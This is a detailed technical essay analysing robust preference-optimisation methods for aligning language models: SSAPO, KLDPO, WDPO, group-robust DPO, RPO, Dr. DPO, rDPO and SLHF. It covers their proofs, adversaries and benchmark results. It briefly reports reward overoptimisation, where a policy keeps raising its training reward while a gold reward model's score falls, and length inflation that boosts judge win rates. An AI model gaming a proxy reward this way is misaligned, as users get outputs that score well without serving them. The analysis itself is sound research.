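A proof about the solution of a robust problem applies to a trained model only if training gets close to that solution. If a policy's worst-case value is within κ of the maximum, its regret in the ball is at most 2Lε + κ. Likewise, a policy within κ of the maximum of the DPO objective has regret of at most 2Lδ + κ. For transformers, nobody has a useful bound on κ in either case.

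Even with κ = 0, the guarantee covers users only if their preferences lie in the ball, so the radius matters, but a larger one is not always safer. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* tests the effect of the radius on simulated investments in ten assets, with 200 training datasets for each radius and sample size. As the radius grew, performance on new data first improved and then deteriorated. It peaked roughly where the computed worst case had become a valid bound in almost every simulation.

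The paper suggests holding out some of the data, for example 20%, and choosing the radius by testing candidate values on it. For preference data, this can detect overfitting to a small sample but not how far users differ from annotators, since the held-out comparisons come from the same annotators as the rest.

The payoff is also only a proxy for what users want. In DPO and SGPO, as in the blue-sky example, the payoff can improve while the model still favours the wrong answer. In RLHF, optimising the proxy too hard can do harm. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model peaked and then fell.

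Their own experiments compare the highest score each method reached on a held-out gold reward model, which is only a stand-in for users. Training to maximise the worst-case reward had the lowest peak of the four methods, at 0.79. Ordinary PPO reached 1.20, and GRPO, a related method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, reached 1.27. Their regret-based method reached 1.43. It adds a bonus, estimated from sampled responses, to GRPO's rewards, so it only approximates the exact solution in the two-response example. Even with the limitations of the gold model, the results are a reason not to judge a robust method by its worst-case value.

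## SSAPO: the algorithm built on SGPO and its experiments

Chu and colleagues implement SGPO in an algorithm called Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO), in which the adversary is meant to keep errors in the policy's own labels from disrupting training. With GPT-4 as the judge, its models outperform those trained with several other methods. But the adversary cancels out of the published update, and the experiments measure the quality of the final models, not whether training converges.

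### One round of training

Ordinary DPO on a small seed set of labelled comparisons produces the starting policy. Each round then takes a batch of new prompts through five steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt and labels the one with the higher implied reward as preferred.
2. Each labelled pair then has a margin mᵢ under the current policy.
3. K straight lines replace the DPO loss −log σ(m), so that a linear program can handle it.
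4. The linear program finds the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the margins.
5. The policy takes gradient steps against that distribution, which stays fixed until the next round.

The policy labels pairs by its own implied reward, so a new pair never starts with a negative margin. DPO then raises the margin further, whether the label is right or wrong. An adversary could limit this increase. Low margins take the least budget to reverse, so a small budget has the most effect on pairs where the policy is nearly indifferent, and those labels are probably the least reliable.

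### The linear program

Let the lines be ℓₖ(ξ) = aₖ + bₖξ, and let the approximate loss at ξ be the highest of them. The program divides the probability mass of pair i into shares sᵢₖ, one for each line, and may move each share to a different margin. The variable qᵢₖ is the size of the share times the distance it moves down. The adversary maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖ · ℓₖ(mᵢ − qᵢₖ/sᵢₖ)

subject to

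Σₖ sᵢₖ = 1 for every pair, sᵢₖ ≥ 0, and (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ |qᵢₖ| ≤ ε.

The division by sᵢₖ disappears because the lines are straight. Each term equals sᵢₖ(aₖ + bₖmᵢ) − bₖqᵢₖ, which is linear in both variables.

In the earlier example with margins 2 and 0 and ε = 0.25, the adversary moved half of the second pair's mass from 0 to −1. That pair then has two shares of ½, one with q = 0 and the other with q = ½. The movement averaged over the two pairs is 0.25, which is the whole budget.

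The February version, *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* (2025), justifies the program by stating that the maximum of several linear functions is concave. The maximum is actually convex, but the error is harmless because the theorem behind the program only requires each individual function to be concave.

With six lines, 30,000 pairs require 360,000 variables. SSAPO therefore splits the pairs at random into groups, usually of 100, solves a separate program for each group and averages the distributions. The average still lies in the original ball, but the adversary now has the same limit on how far it can shift each group's distribution, so it can no longer concentrate the whole shift on the weakest pairs in the dataset. If each pair in the example were its own group, the worst-case loss would be 0.537 instead of 0.565. Random groups of 100 should reduce it much less, since each resembles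 the whole dataset.

Even with groups, the solver is slow. Chu and colleagues use sequential least squares programming, a general method for nonlinear problems, and report 45 minutes of CPU time for groups of 100 and 630 minutes for groups of 300. Both the solver and the groups seem unnecessary. If margins have a lower limit, the adversary does best, as in the two-pair example, by moving mass from the lowest margins to that limit. It can therefore sort the pairs by margin, which takes a fraction of a second for 30,000 pairs, and work upwards until the budget runs out.

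### Margins or probabilities

The lines that Chu and colleagues give for their experiments do not approximate the DPO loss as a function of the margin. They are

ℓₖ(x) = −(K/k)(x − k/K) − log(k/K), for k = 1, …, K,

which are the tangents to −log x at K evenly spaced points up to 1. With K = 6, the highest line at x = 0.5 has the value 0.693, or −log 0.5. The DPO loss at a margin of 0.5 is 0.474. At a margin of 0 the discrepancy is larger, 2.79 against 0.693, so the lines are not the lower approximation that the method calls for.

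They do make sense if x is σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the label. The ball would then limit the average change in probability, unlike the February version's ball around the data or the later ball around the margins. The adversary would have a best response, because probabilities cannot fall below zero and the highest line is finite at zero.

But K would then limit the damage the adversary can do, as well as control the accuracy of the approximation. The exact loss −log x is infinite at x = 0, where the highest line reaches only 1 + log K, a cap that rises without limit as K increases. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* presents a large K as a way to recover the exact adversary, but on this scale the exact adversary could make the average loss infinite with any positive ε.

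### How the adversary drops out of the update

Algorithm 1 in the NeurIPS version multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the sum of its shares, Σₖ sᵢₖ, which the program requires to be 1. Every pair therefore has the same weight whatever the adversary does, and the printed update is ordinary DPO on the policy's own labels. In the example, the adversary uses its whole budget on the second pair, but that pair's weight is still ½ + ½ = 1.

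The adversary's choice lies in where the shares go, so a useful weight has to depend on the shifted margins ξᵢₖ = mᵢ − qᵢₖ/sᵢₖ. With the shifts held fixed, the gradient of the shifted loss gives pair i the weight

Σₖ sᵢₖ σ(−ξᵢₖ) / σ(−mᵢ)

relative to DPO. For the second pair this is 1.23, or 1.12 after allowing for the fixed edge of the window.

On the unbounded line, the printed update's equal weights are correct because the exact robust update there is also ordinary DPO, so the linear program is unnecessary in this case.

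The NeurIPS version also mentions an optional penalty that pulls the policy's margins towards the shifted ones. This would let the adversary affect training, but differently from SGPO's objective. If the adversary shifts a margin from 0 to −1, the robust gradient pushes that margin up harder than DPO would, whereas a squared penalty centred on −1 pulls it down. The penalty would therefore make the policy less confident about the pairs the adversary targets, which may be sensible when the policy generated the labels itself. SGPO's theorems do not cover this penalty.

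A search did not find the code repository named in the paper, so it remains unclear whether the experiments used equal weights, the penalty or something else.

Other differences from the theory would remain after fixing the weights. The solver computes the worst case only once per round, from the margins at the start, and the policy trains against it for the whole round. Each round also brings new prompts and the policy's latest labels, so the objective changes between rounds and a convergence theorem for one fixed dataset would not apply.

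### The experiments

The experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. Chu and colleagues kept the labels of 2,000 as seed data and used only the prompts from the rest, in batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, although Chu and colleagues describe the seed labels as human. Since GPT-4 also judges both benchmarks, the results provide little direct evidence about people's preferences.

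The main model, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on example conversations but not yet on preferences, went through all three rounds. Meta had already trained the other model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on preferences, so the 2,000 seed labels were not its only preference data. The implementation details list two rounds for Llama, but the main description of the experiments gives three.

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations from 0 to 10. The experiments compared SSAPO with DPO on the seed data alone, iterative DPO with labels from an outside model, and SPA, an earlier method that also has the policy label its own responses.

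| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| Mistral, iterative DPO with a reward model | 11.87% | 9.46% | 6.98 |
| Mistral, iterative DPO with a language model as judge | 9.28% | 9.18% | 6.67 |
| Mistral, SPA | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |
| Mistral, SSAPO | 24.44% | 35.82% | 6.68 |
| Llama, DPO | 20.61% | 18.04% | – |
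| Llama, SPA | 21.85% | 24.95% | 7.86 |
| Llama, SSAPO | 33.33% | 40.12% | 8.03 |

SSAPO has the highest win rates for both models, and Llama also improves on MT-Bench. Mistral's MT-Bench score is lower than with SPA or even DPO on the seed data, so it does not support the claim of better responses across tasks. Most of the comparison figures come from the SPA paper, so differences in implementation may account for part of SSAPO's lead.

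The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model also beats the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large, which has a length-controlled win rate of 21.4% and a raw win rate of 32.7%. SSAPO plausibly taught the smaller model a style that suits the benchmark, since three rounds of self-labelling seem unlikely to have made it better overall.

Length is part of that style. In three runs with different seed data, answers averaged 2,121, 2,648 and 3,416 characters, and the raw win rates rose with length, from 24.47% to 29.10% to 32.92%. The length-controlled win rates stayed between 22.43% and 23.75%. One of the published sample prompts is about whether the sentence "You acted really crazy last night" is offensive. The SSAPO model's answer spends three paragraphs on tone and context and concludes that the sentence may or may not be offensive. The DPO model's answer is also inconclusive but is only three sentences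 long.

### What the ablations can tell

*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization* varies ε, the number of lines K and the group size G, all on Mistral.

| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 19.76% | 26.58% |
| ε = 0.01 | 24.44% | 35.82% |
| ε = 0.03 | 22.42% | 32.30% |
| ε = 0.05 | 23.20% | 32.92% |
| ε = 0.1 | 19.78% | 25.84% |
| K = 5 | 22.89% | 29.19% |
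| K = 6 | 23.20% | 32.92% |
| K = 7 | 19.05% | 25.84% |
| G = 100 | 13.70% | 10.00% |
| G = 200 | 14.81% | 11.74% |
| G = 300 | 16.95% | 14.91% |

The ε = 0 row is the most useful because it removes only the adversary. It scores 4.4 points above SPA on the length-controlled measure, so only the remaining 4.7 points of SSAPO's lead could come from the adversary. This estimate favours SSAPO, because the main table uses the best of the five radii, chosen on the same benchmark. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs.

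If the printed update produced these numbers, ε had no effect on training, and the five radii are five runs of the same algorithm. Their length-controlled win rates span 4.7 points, whereas those of the runs with different seed data span only 1.3. This is some evidence that ε did matter and that the code differed from the printed algorithm. The results for K suggest that the spread could instead be noise, because going from six lines to seven should barely change the adversary, yet it lowers the win rate by 4.2 points, almost as much as removing the adversary. Several runs with each setting would show how much of the variation is noise.

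The tables are also inconsistent. The default group size is 100, but the row for G = 100 has a win rate of 13.70%, far below the other SSAPO results and below SPA. Perhaps the group-size test stopped after fewer rounds, but the description does not mention this. The row for K = 6 is identical to the one for ε = 0.05, which suggests that the K test used that radius instead of the better 0.01. The rows for K = 7 and ε = 0.1 have the same raw win rate to two decimals but different length-controlled rates, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

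The NeurIPS version adds a direct test of robustness that flips 25% of the labels. Mistral's win rate fell, as expected, but Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. Robustness to noise can explain a small loss, but not a ten-point gain. Flipped labels keep margins from growing without bound, as the one-margin example showed, and perhaps Llama benefited from that. Llama's results may also vary a lot between runs. In either case, flipping labels, which is unrelated to the adversary, came with a change in Llama's score almost as large as SSAPO's 11.5-point lead over SPA. Training on the same flipped labels with ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, several times each, would isolate the adversary's contribution.

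### How to test convergence

On final quality, the experiments support only the claim that this implementation of self-labelling, starting from 2,000 labels, produces answers that GPT-4 rates higher than those of the listed alternatives. Chu and colleagues also plot benchmark results after each training round and describe a consistent upward trend over the first two. These results don't establish convergence, because a win rate can rise while the policy moves away from an equilibrium, or stay level while the policy keeps changing.

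The worst-case value V, computed after every round on one fixed set of comparisons, would be a better measure. A natural choice for this set is the original UltraFeedback response pairs whose labels SSAPO discarded. With a lower limit on the margins, the sorting method needs little compute to calculate V.

The theorem's linear rate is about distances between policies. One could test for it by measuring how far the margins on the fixed set move in each round and checking whether each move is smaller than the last by a similar factor. Three rounds give three distances and therefore two ratios, and Llama's two rounds give only one ratio, so a serious test would need a longer run.

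Starting from different policies would test whether training contracts, and self-labelling gives a reason to doubt that it does. Suppose one policy gives the first of two responses a margin of 0.1 over the second, and another policy gives it a margin of −0.1. Self-labelling then marks the first response as preferred for one policy and the second response as preferred for the other. After one DPO step of size 1 on the margin, the margins are about 0.575 and −0.575, so the distance between the policies has grown from 0.2 to 1.15.

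## Robust objectives whose adversary has a formula or a short list of groups

SSAPO has to run a solver to find its worst-case distribution. If a KL penalty on the adversary replaces the Wasserstein ball, the worst case has a formula, and the game becomes a single objective that gradient ascent can maximise.

### The KL penalty

Let f = log σ(m) be the log-likelihood of a comparison and P̂ the distribution of the data. The adversary chooses P to minimise

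E_P[f] + τ KL(P ‖ P̂),

where τ > 0 sets the price of moving away from the data. Let Z be the average of exp(−f/τ) over the data, and let P* be the distribution that multiplies each comparison's probability by exp(−f/τ)/Z. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every P,

E_P[f] + τ KL(P ‖ P̂) = τ KL(P ‖ P*) − τ log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on P, and it is smallest at P = P*, where it is zero. The worst-case value is therefore

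V(θ) = −τ log E[exp(−f/τ)].

For two comparisons with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −2.1, and with τ = 1, the factors exp(−f) are 1.11 and 8.17, so the adversary gives the comparisons weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. V is −1.53, while the plain average of the log-likelihoods is −1.10.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of V is DPO's gradient with these weights held fixed. DPO already multiplies the gradient of each margin by σ(−m), which is 9.2 times as large for the badly fitted pair as for the other, and the adversary's weights raise that ratio to 68.

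SGPO's closed form on the unbounded line only subtracts a constant from the DPO objective, but this one moves the solution. With 25% of the labels flipped and the margin as the only parameter, V peaks at

m = τ/(1 + τ) · ln 3.

At τ = 1 this is 0.55, half of DPO's margin.

V stays the same between steps, never exceeds zero, and is concave in θ whenever every f is, so the ascent proof for a single policy applies. A smaller τ makes V less smooth, however. In the flipped-label example, the curvature bound L rises from ¼ to ¼ + 1/(4τ). At τ = 1, the proof allows a step size of 2, and two such steps from m = 0 reach 0.546. At τ = 0.005, the proof allows a step size of only 0.02. As τ approaches zero, V approaches the payoff against an adversary that can reweight the labels freely, which has a kink at m = 0.

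This adversary can only reweight comparisons that are already in the data. If every copy of a comparison has the same clean label, the adversary has no reversed label to shift weight towards, and the margin grows without bound as in DPO. A Wasserstein ball around the data can also contain distributions with reversed labels. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that the shifts a robust method covers depend on the kind of uncertainty set as well as its radius.

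### WDPO and KLDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy against the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the dataset. KLDPO measures the radius by KL divergence, and WDPO measures it by Wasserstein distance over comparisons. The set of allowed distributions stays fixed in both methods while the policy changes.

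If the adversary is limited to a KL ball of radius ρ instead of being penalized, the worst-case value is the maximum over τ of −τρ − τ log E[exp(−f/τ)], and the best τ depends on the policy. KLDPO keeps τ constant, so its effective radius varies during training. In the two-comparison example, the adversary's weights have a KL divergence of 0.33 from the data. If training brings the log-likelihoods to −0.1 and −0.3, the same τ gives a divergence of 0.005.

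Xu and colleagues present KLDPO's weights as an approximation because the formula subtracts the average loss before taking exponentials. That subtraction cancels when the weights are normalised, so the weights are exact for the chosen τ and batch. But the weights have to be held constant when computing the gradient, which the printed algorithm does not specify. In the example, differentiating through them would multiply the well-fitted pair's gradient by −0.09 instead of 0.12, and training would make that pair's fit worse. Batch size also matters, since the only comparison in a batch of one gets a weight of 1, which turns KLDPO into DPO.

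WDPO uses a root-mean-square distance, for which a known result approximates the robust loss by

average loss + ρ · √(average ‖∇ℓ‖²),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. Text has no such gradient, so WDPO differentiates with respect to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model. To reduce noise in small batches, the implementation also drops the square root, on the grounds that √x < x. This holds only for x above 1. If the average squared norm is 0.01, the penalty should be 0.1ρ, but the code applies 0.01ρ.

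Xu and colleagues prove their theorems for log-linear policies with bounded parameters, assuming that the features vary in every direction under every distribution in the ball. They bound the distance between the exact robust solution for n comparisons and the one for unlimited data. This bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), whereas DPO's shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving the robust bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

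This is statistical error, which is separate from the convergence of training. A run can converge to the exact solution for a small, unrepresentative dataset, and more data won't stop a run from cycling. The theorems hold for any solver that finds the exact solution, but they don't show that gradient steps will find it. One step of the proof does establish that the worst-case loss is strongly convex, so proximal steps on V converge linearly, as in the repaired argument for SGPO. But with β = 0.1 and parameters of norm at most 10, the guaranteed curvature is below 0.0002.

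The proof also has a gap. Its concentration bound holds for one policy chosen in advance, but the proof applies it to a policy fitted to the same data. The usual repair, a bound that holds for all policies at once, would add a factor that grows with the number of parameters. The slow rate may be an artefact of the proof, which bounds a difference in loss and then takes a square root to get a distance. Xu and colleagues describe improving the rate as an open question.

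*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a minibatch gradient method for training, with a convergence theorem for log-linear policies. The paper limits the adversary by total variation, the share of probability that the adversary may move. If this adversary can only reweight the data, it moves weight from the best-fitted comparisons to the worst-fitted one. With a share of 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.4 and 0.6.

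Xu and colleagues first train GPT-2 on preferences that reward text expressing mostly one emotion, then evaluate it as the reward gradually shifts towards another. DPO does best near the training mixture and gets worse as the reward shifts, while WDPO and KLDPO stay roughly level. In a second experiment, WDPO and KLDPO also beat DPO on five reward scores, three of which were not used in training.

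A third experiment uses general benchmarks, which provide less evidence about shifts in preferences. For Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 scores 0.75 on instruction following, against 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 on mathematics, against 0.03. It scores lower than DPO on multistep reasoning, 0.36 against 0.44. The 8-billion-parameter DPO model does worse in mathematics than the 3-billion-parameter one, which scores 0.08, so DPO training may have damaged the larger model. The comparison doesn't include the model before preference training, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved it or harmed it less than DPO did.

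### An adversary that weights groups

Sometimes developers know which groups of people their data come from. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers response A and 20% from a group that prefers B. If the policy's input does not identify the group, DPO converges to a margin of log 4 in favour of A. The log-likelihood is then −0.22 for the majority and −1.61 for the minority. The policy that maximises the worst-group log-likelihood has a margin of zero, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.69 for both groups.

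*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) maximises this worst-group payoff. Its method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of that name. It also puts the group's name in the prompt so that the policy can answer each group differently, which removes the conflict entirely in the example. Weighting still matters when groups share parameters or when some groups are harder to fit.

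The adversary has only one number to choose per group, its weight α_g, and the weights sum to one. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a comparison from the dataset and note its group g.
2. Multiply α_g by exp(η_α · loss · N/N_g), where N_g of the N comparisons come from group g, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step for the policy on that comparison, scaled by α_g · N/N_g.

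The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often. The printed algorithm omits the minus sign from the loss, which would reverse both updates. This is presumably a slip, because the convergence proof assumes a non-negative loss.

For a loss that is convex in the parameters, the error of the average iterate falls like 1/√T. Log-linear policies with bounded parameters have such a loss, and Ramesh and colleagues note that fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model gives a log-linear policy. Unlike in the preference games between two policies, the average here is over parameters, so a developer can keep it as a running mean. But the algorithm returns the last iterate, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that both players update from the old values, while in the algorithm the policy updates using the new group weights.

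Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most common answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. They used IPO's squared loss instead of DPO's loss. Over five random seeds, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than plain IPO for the country with the worst results, and its losses were more even across countries. The adversary raised the weights of the two countries that the model fitted worst before preference training.

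In synthetic tests with two groups and 300 comparisons, the robust methods usually had a lower worst-group loss than the plain ones. In one setting, robust IPO overfitted and chose worse actions than plain IPO. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit from the robust methods when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

*TPO* (2026) combines several kinds of shift in a hierarchy in which the adversary can change the mix of groups, the prompts within a group and the preferences for a given prompt. It argues that earlier methods, including WDPO and KLDPO, lack a single objective that covers all three.

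### A reward model as the adversary

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) let the adversary choose the reward function. Let b be a baseline policy, and let ℓ(r) be the average loss of a reward function r on the annotators' comparisons. The payoff is

J(π, r) = η( E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + ℓ(r).

The adversary lowers the payoff by giving the policy's responses low rewards, but contradicting the annotators raises ℓ(r). It can therefore be most pessimistic about responses for which the data provide little information. The objective includes a baseline term because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

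As written, the policy moves first and the adversary has to solve a hard problem in reply. If the adversary moves first instead, the policy's best response is the RLHF solution π_r = π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. Its reward minus the KL penalty is then β log Z(x), so the payoff becomes

η E_b[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + ℓ(r).

By the identity behind DPO, the bracket equals −β log(π_r(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and ℓ(r) becomes the DPO loss. Minimising over r is therefore the same as maximising

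E[log σ(m)] + ηβ E_b[log π(y|x)]

over policies. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset for this and call the result regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

Exchanging the order of play requires a compact set of reward functions and a payoff that is convex in r, or nearly convex in a precise sense. Linear reward functions with bounded coefficients qualify. The policy must also be able to choose any distribution over the responses the reference policy can produce.

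Equal values for the two orders of play are not enough, because the goal is to find the policy as well as its value. In the detailed-or-brief game, every policy is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, but only one has a worst-case value of 0.6. The KL penalty solves this problem by making the best response to each reward function unique. Transformers with limited capacity don't generally satisfy the conditions, so RPO is a sensible objective for them, but there is no proof that it solves the original game.

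The ascent proof covers the new objective if it is smooth, and the objective is concave for log-linear policies. The supervised term can also determine the policy that training approaches. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain only comparisons in which A beats B. DPO's objective approaches its supremum as long as B's probability goes to zero relative to A's, even if half of the probability ends up on the untested third response. With the supervised term, the objective approaches its supremum only if A's probability goes to one.

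Liu and colleagues also show that the reward shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well is at most of order 1/√N for N comparisons. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because with 150 prompts per model the standard error is about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

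### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A worst-case adversary gives more weight to a comparison that fits badly, whether the policy hasn't learned it yet or the label is wrong. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) makes the general point that an unrestricted worst case makes outliers even more extreme, which is the opposite of resisting corrupted data. *DORO* (2021) identifies this sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of the poor performance and instability of robust training.

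Suppose a batch has eight easy comparisons with log-likelihoods of −0.1, a difficult but correct one at −1.1 and a mislabelled one at −4.1. Here is how different methods would weight them:

| Method | Eight easy pairs | Difficult pair | Mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| KL adversary, τ = 1 | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| KL adversary after dropping the worst tenth | 75% | 25% | 0% |
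| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 95% | 4% | 0.2% |

The third row follows the idea of DORO, which, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), filters out the worst-fitting examples at each gradient update. The adversary then concentrates on the difficult pair, as intended. But if the pair at −4.1 is correct and comes from a small minority, the filter removes data from the people robust training was supposed to protect.

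Dr. DPO is the method of Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They describe it as optimising against worst-case pairs, but their formula has the opposite sign. It maximises

β′ log E[exp(f/β′)],

and its weights are proportional to exp(f/β′), so they are smallest for the pairs that fit worst. In the two-comparison example with β′ = 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, the reverse of the KL adversary's. Wu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a flipped pair gets almost no weight. The policy and the weights both maximise the same quantity, so there is no adversary and no game.

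The sign also matters for the paper's Theorem 4.2, which bounds the loss on an "ideal" distribution near the data distribution by the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that goes to zero as the dataset grows. This bound cannot hold for every nearby distribution, because it fails for the data distribution itself. In the two-comparison example, the DPO loss on the data is 1.10, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.67.

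At its default setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO maximises the average of σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the labels. Reversing a random share ε of the labels turns an average of s into ε + (1 − 2ε)s. The same policy therefore remains the best for any ε below one half, and Dr. DPO doesn't require knowing ε. But σ(m) isn't concave, so training is no longer guaranteed to reach a global maximum, even with log-linear policies. A pair at margin −5 contributes almost no gradient, even if its label is correct.

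Wu and colleagues flipped different shares of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, trained Pythia-2.8B on them, and measured how often the policy's implied reward ranked test pairs correctly. The table includes rDPO, a method that corrects for noise.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

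Dr. DPO leads at every noise level. Its accuracy still falls as noise increases, because random flips shrink the useful signal, to a fifth of its original size at 40%. GPT-4 judged Dr. DPO's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 56.7% of the time without added flips and 61.7% of the time with 40% flipped. Random errors should not improve a model, so these win rates probably vary a good deal between runs.

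Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive rDPO by assuming that each label is wrong with a known probability ε. Their objective for a comparison is

[ (1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε),

and its average over the random flips is exactly the DPO objective for the true label. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, it simplifies to

log σ(m) + εm/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term is linear in the margin, so rDPO has the same curvature as DPO and is concave for log-linear policies. But the rDPO objective has no upper limit. If a comparison appears only once, as is common in preference data, the objective keeps rising as that comparison's margin grows, and the ascent proof needs a bound on the parameters. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the statistical error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Keeping the error constant takes 4 times as much data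 at ε = 0.25 and 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation.

An older heuristic, conservative DPO, also starts from a flip rate but maximises log σ(m) − εm. This is the worst-case value that the February version of SGPO gives a single comparison with a positive margin. The worst-case method therefore lowers the margin in response to possible flips, while rDPO raises it. The adversary represents users who may disagree with correct labels, whereas rDPO assumes that the labels record users' preferences incorrectly.

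The experiments don't show which assumption fits real preference data. Wu and colleagues flip labels at random but don't change the users, and Xu and colleagues change the reward used for evaluation but don't add label errors.

The same problem can arise with groups. If 40% of one group's labels are randomly flipped, no policy can raise that group's average log-likelihood above −0.67, and the adversary of Ramesh and colleagues may keep giving the group weight long after the policy has learned all it can from it. Measuring each group's regret instead would subtract the part of the loss that no policy can remove.

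*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the adversary change the preference probabilities but not the prompts or responses. It argues that uncertainty about preferences persists however much data developers collect, because people disagree and because the same annotator may judge differently at different times. These two causes call for different treatment. If a quarter of annotators consistently prefer the other answer, DPO's margin of ln 3 represents the split correctly, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 and rDPO at ε = 0.25 would push the margin towards infinity, treating the minority's answers as errors. Asking the same annotators twice would help distinguish disagreement from inconsistency, since a stable minority will repeat its answers and most random mistakes won't recur.

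## A second policy that sees the first one's response: SLHF and SMIDA

In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a language model called the leader answers a prompt. The follower reads this answer and tries to write one that people prefer. Training against such a follower favours answers that are hard to improve on, and after training a developer can keep the follower to write second drafts.

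Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for a given prompt x. The leader is a policy π(y|x). The follower is a policy ω(y′|x, y), which takes the leader's response as part of its input. The payoff is

J(π, ω) = E[ p(y ≻ y′) ] − τ_L KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω₀).

Here π₀ and ω₀ are the reference policies, τ_L and τ_F set the strengths of the two penalties, and the follower's KL term is an average over the leader's responses. As in NLHF, the preferences may form cycles.

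### What the follower gains by seeing the response

In the three-response cycle from the discussion of NLHF, a follower without penalties replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader then gets the worst-case win rates found there, 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, so it should always answer A.

These win rates equal the shares of annotators whose favourites are A, B and C. Only annotators whose favourite is the leader's answer prefer it to the follower's reply, so the leader does best by choosing the most common favourite.

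The Nash mixture, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), wins half the time against any opponent that can't see the response. Against this follower, which can see it, the mixture wins only 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345 of the time. No policy can win more than 0.40 against this follower, so the leader's guarantee is lower because the follower sees the response, not because the leader chose a worse policy. The guarantee of 0.5 is the relevant one when people will compare the model's answer with one written independently.

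Pásztor and colleagues consider a deterministic leader an advantage when users need consistent answers. But the leader's choice, like the reward model's top-ranked answer in the same example, is sensitive to small changes in the population. If 3% of all annotators move from the first group to the second, B becomes the largest group's favourite and the leader switches from always answering A to always answering B.

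The follower's advantage comes from seeing the leader's response, not from moving second. If the follower had to commit first to the complete rule "C after A, A after B, B after C", the leader's best answer would still be A, with the same win rate of 0.40. Formenti and colleagues prove more generally that, with or without the KL penalties, if the follower chooses a complete rule for replying, both orders of play have the same value and the Stackelberg equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of that game.

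The follower can also help individual users, whose tastes differ from the population's. Suppose a user keeps rejecting answers until the model gives their favourite. The leader starts with A, the follower improves A to C, and then C to B. In this population, 40% of users see their favourite in the first answer, 65% within two answers and everyone within three. With independent draws from the Nash mixture, the corresponding shares are about 35%, 55% and 69%.

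Much of that gain comes from not repeating an answer, which a simpler rule could also ensure. Offering B after A would satisfy 75% of users by the second answer, compared with 65% for C after A. But C is better than A for everyone whose favourite isn't A, while B is better than A for only some of them.

### The equilibrium with KL penalties

Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium when both penalties are positive and the reference policies give every response nonzero probability. The formula for this equilibrium comes from solving the RLHF problem twice.

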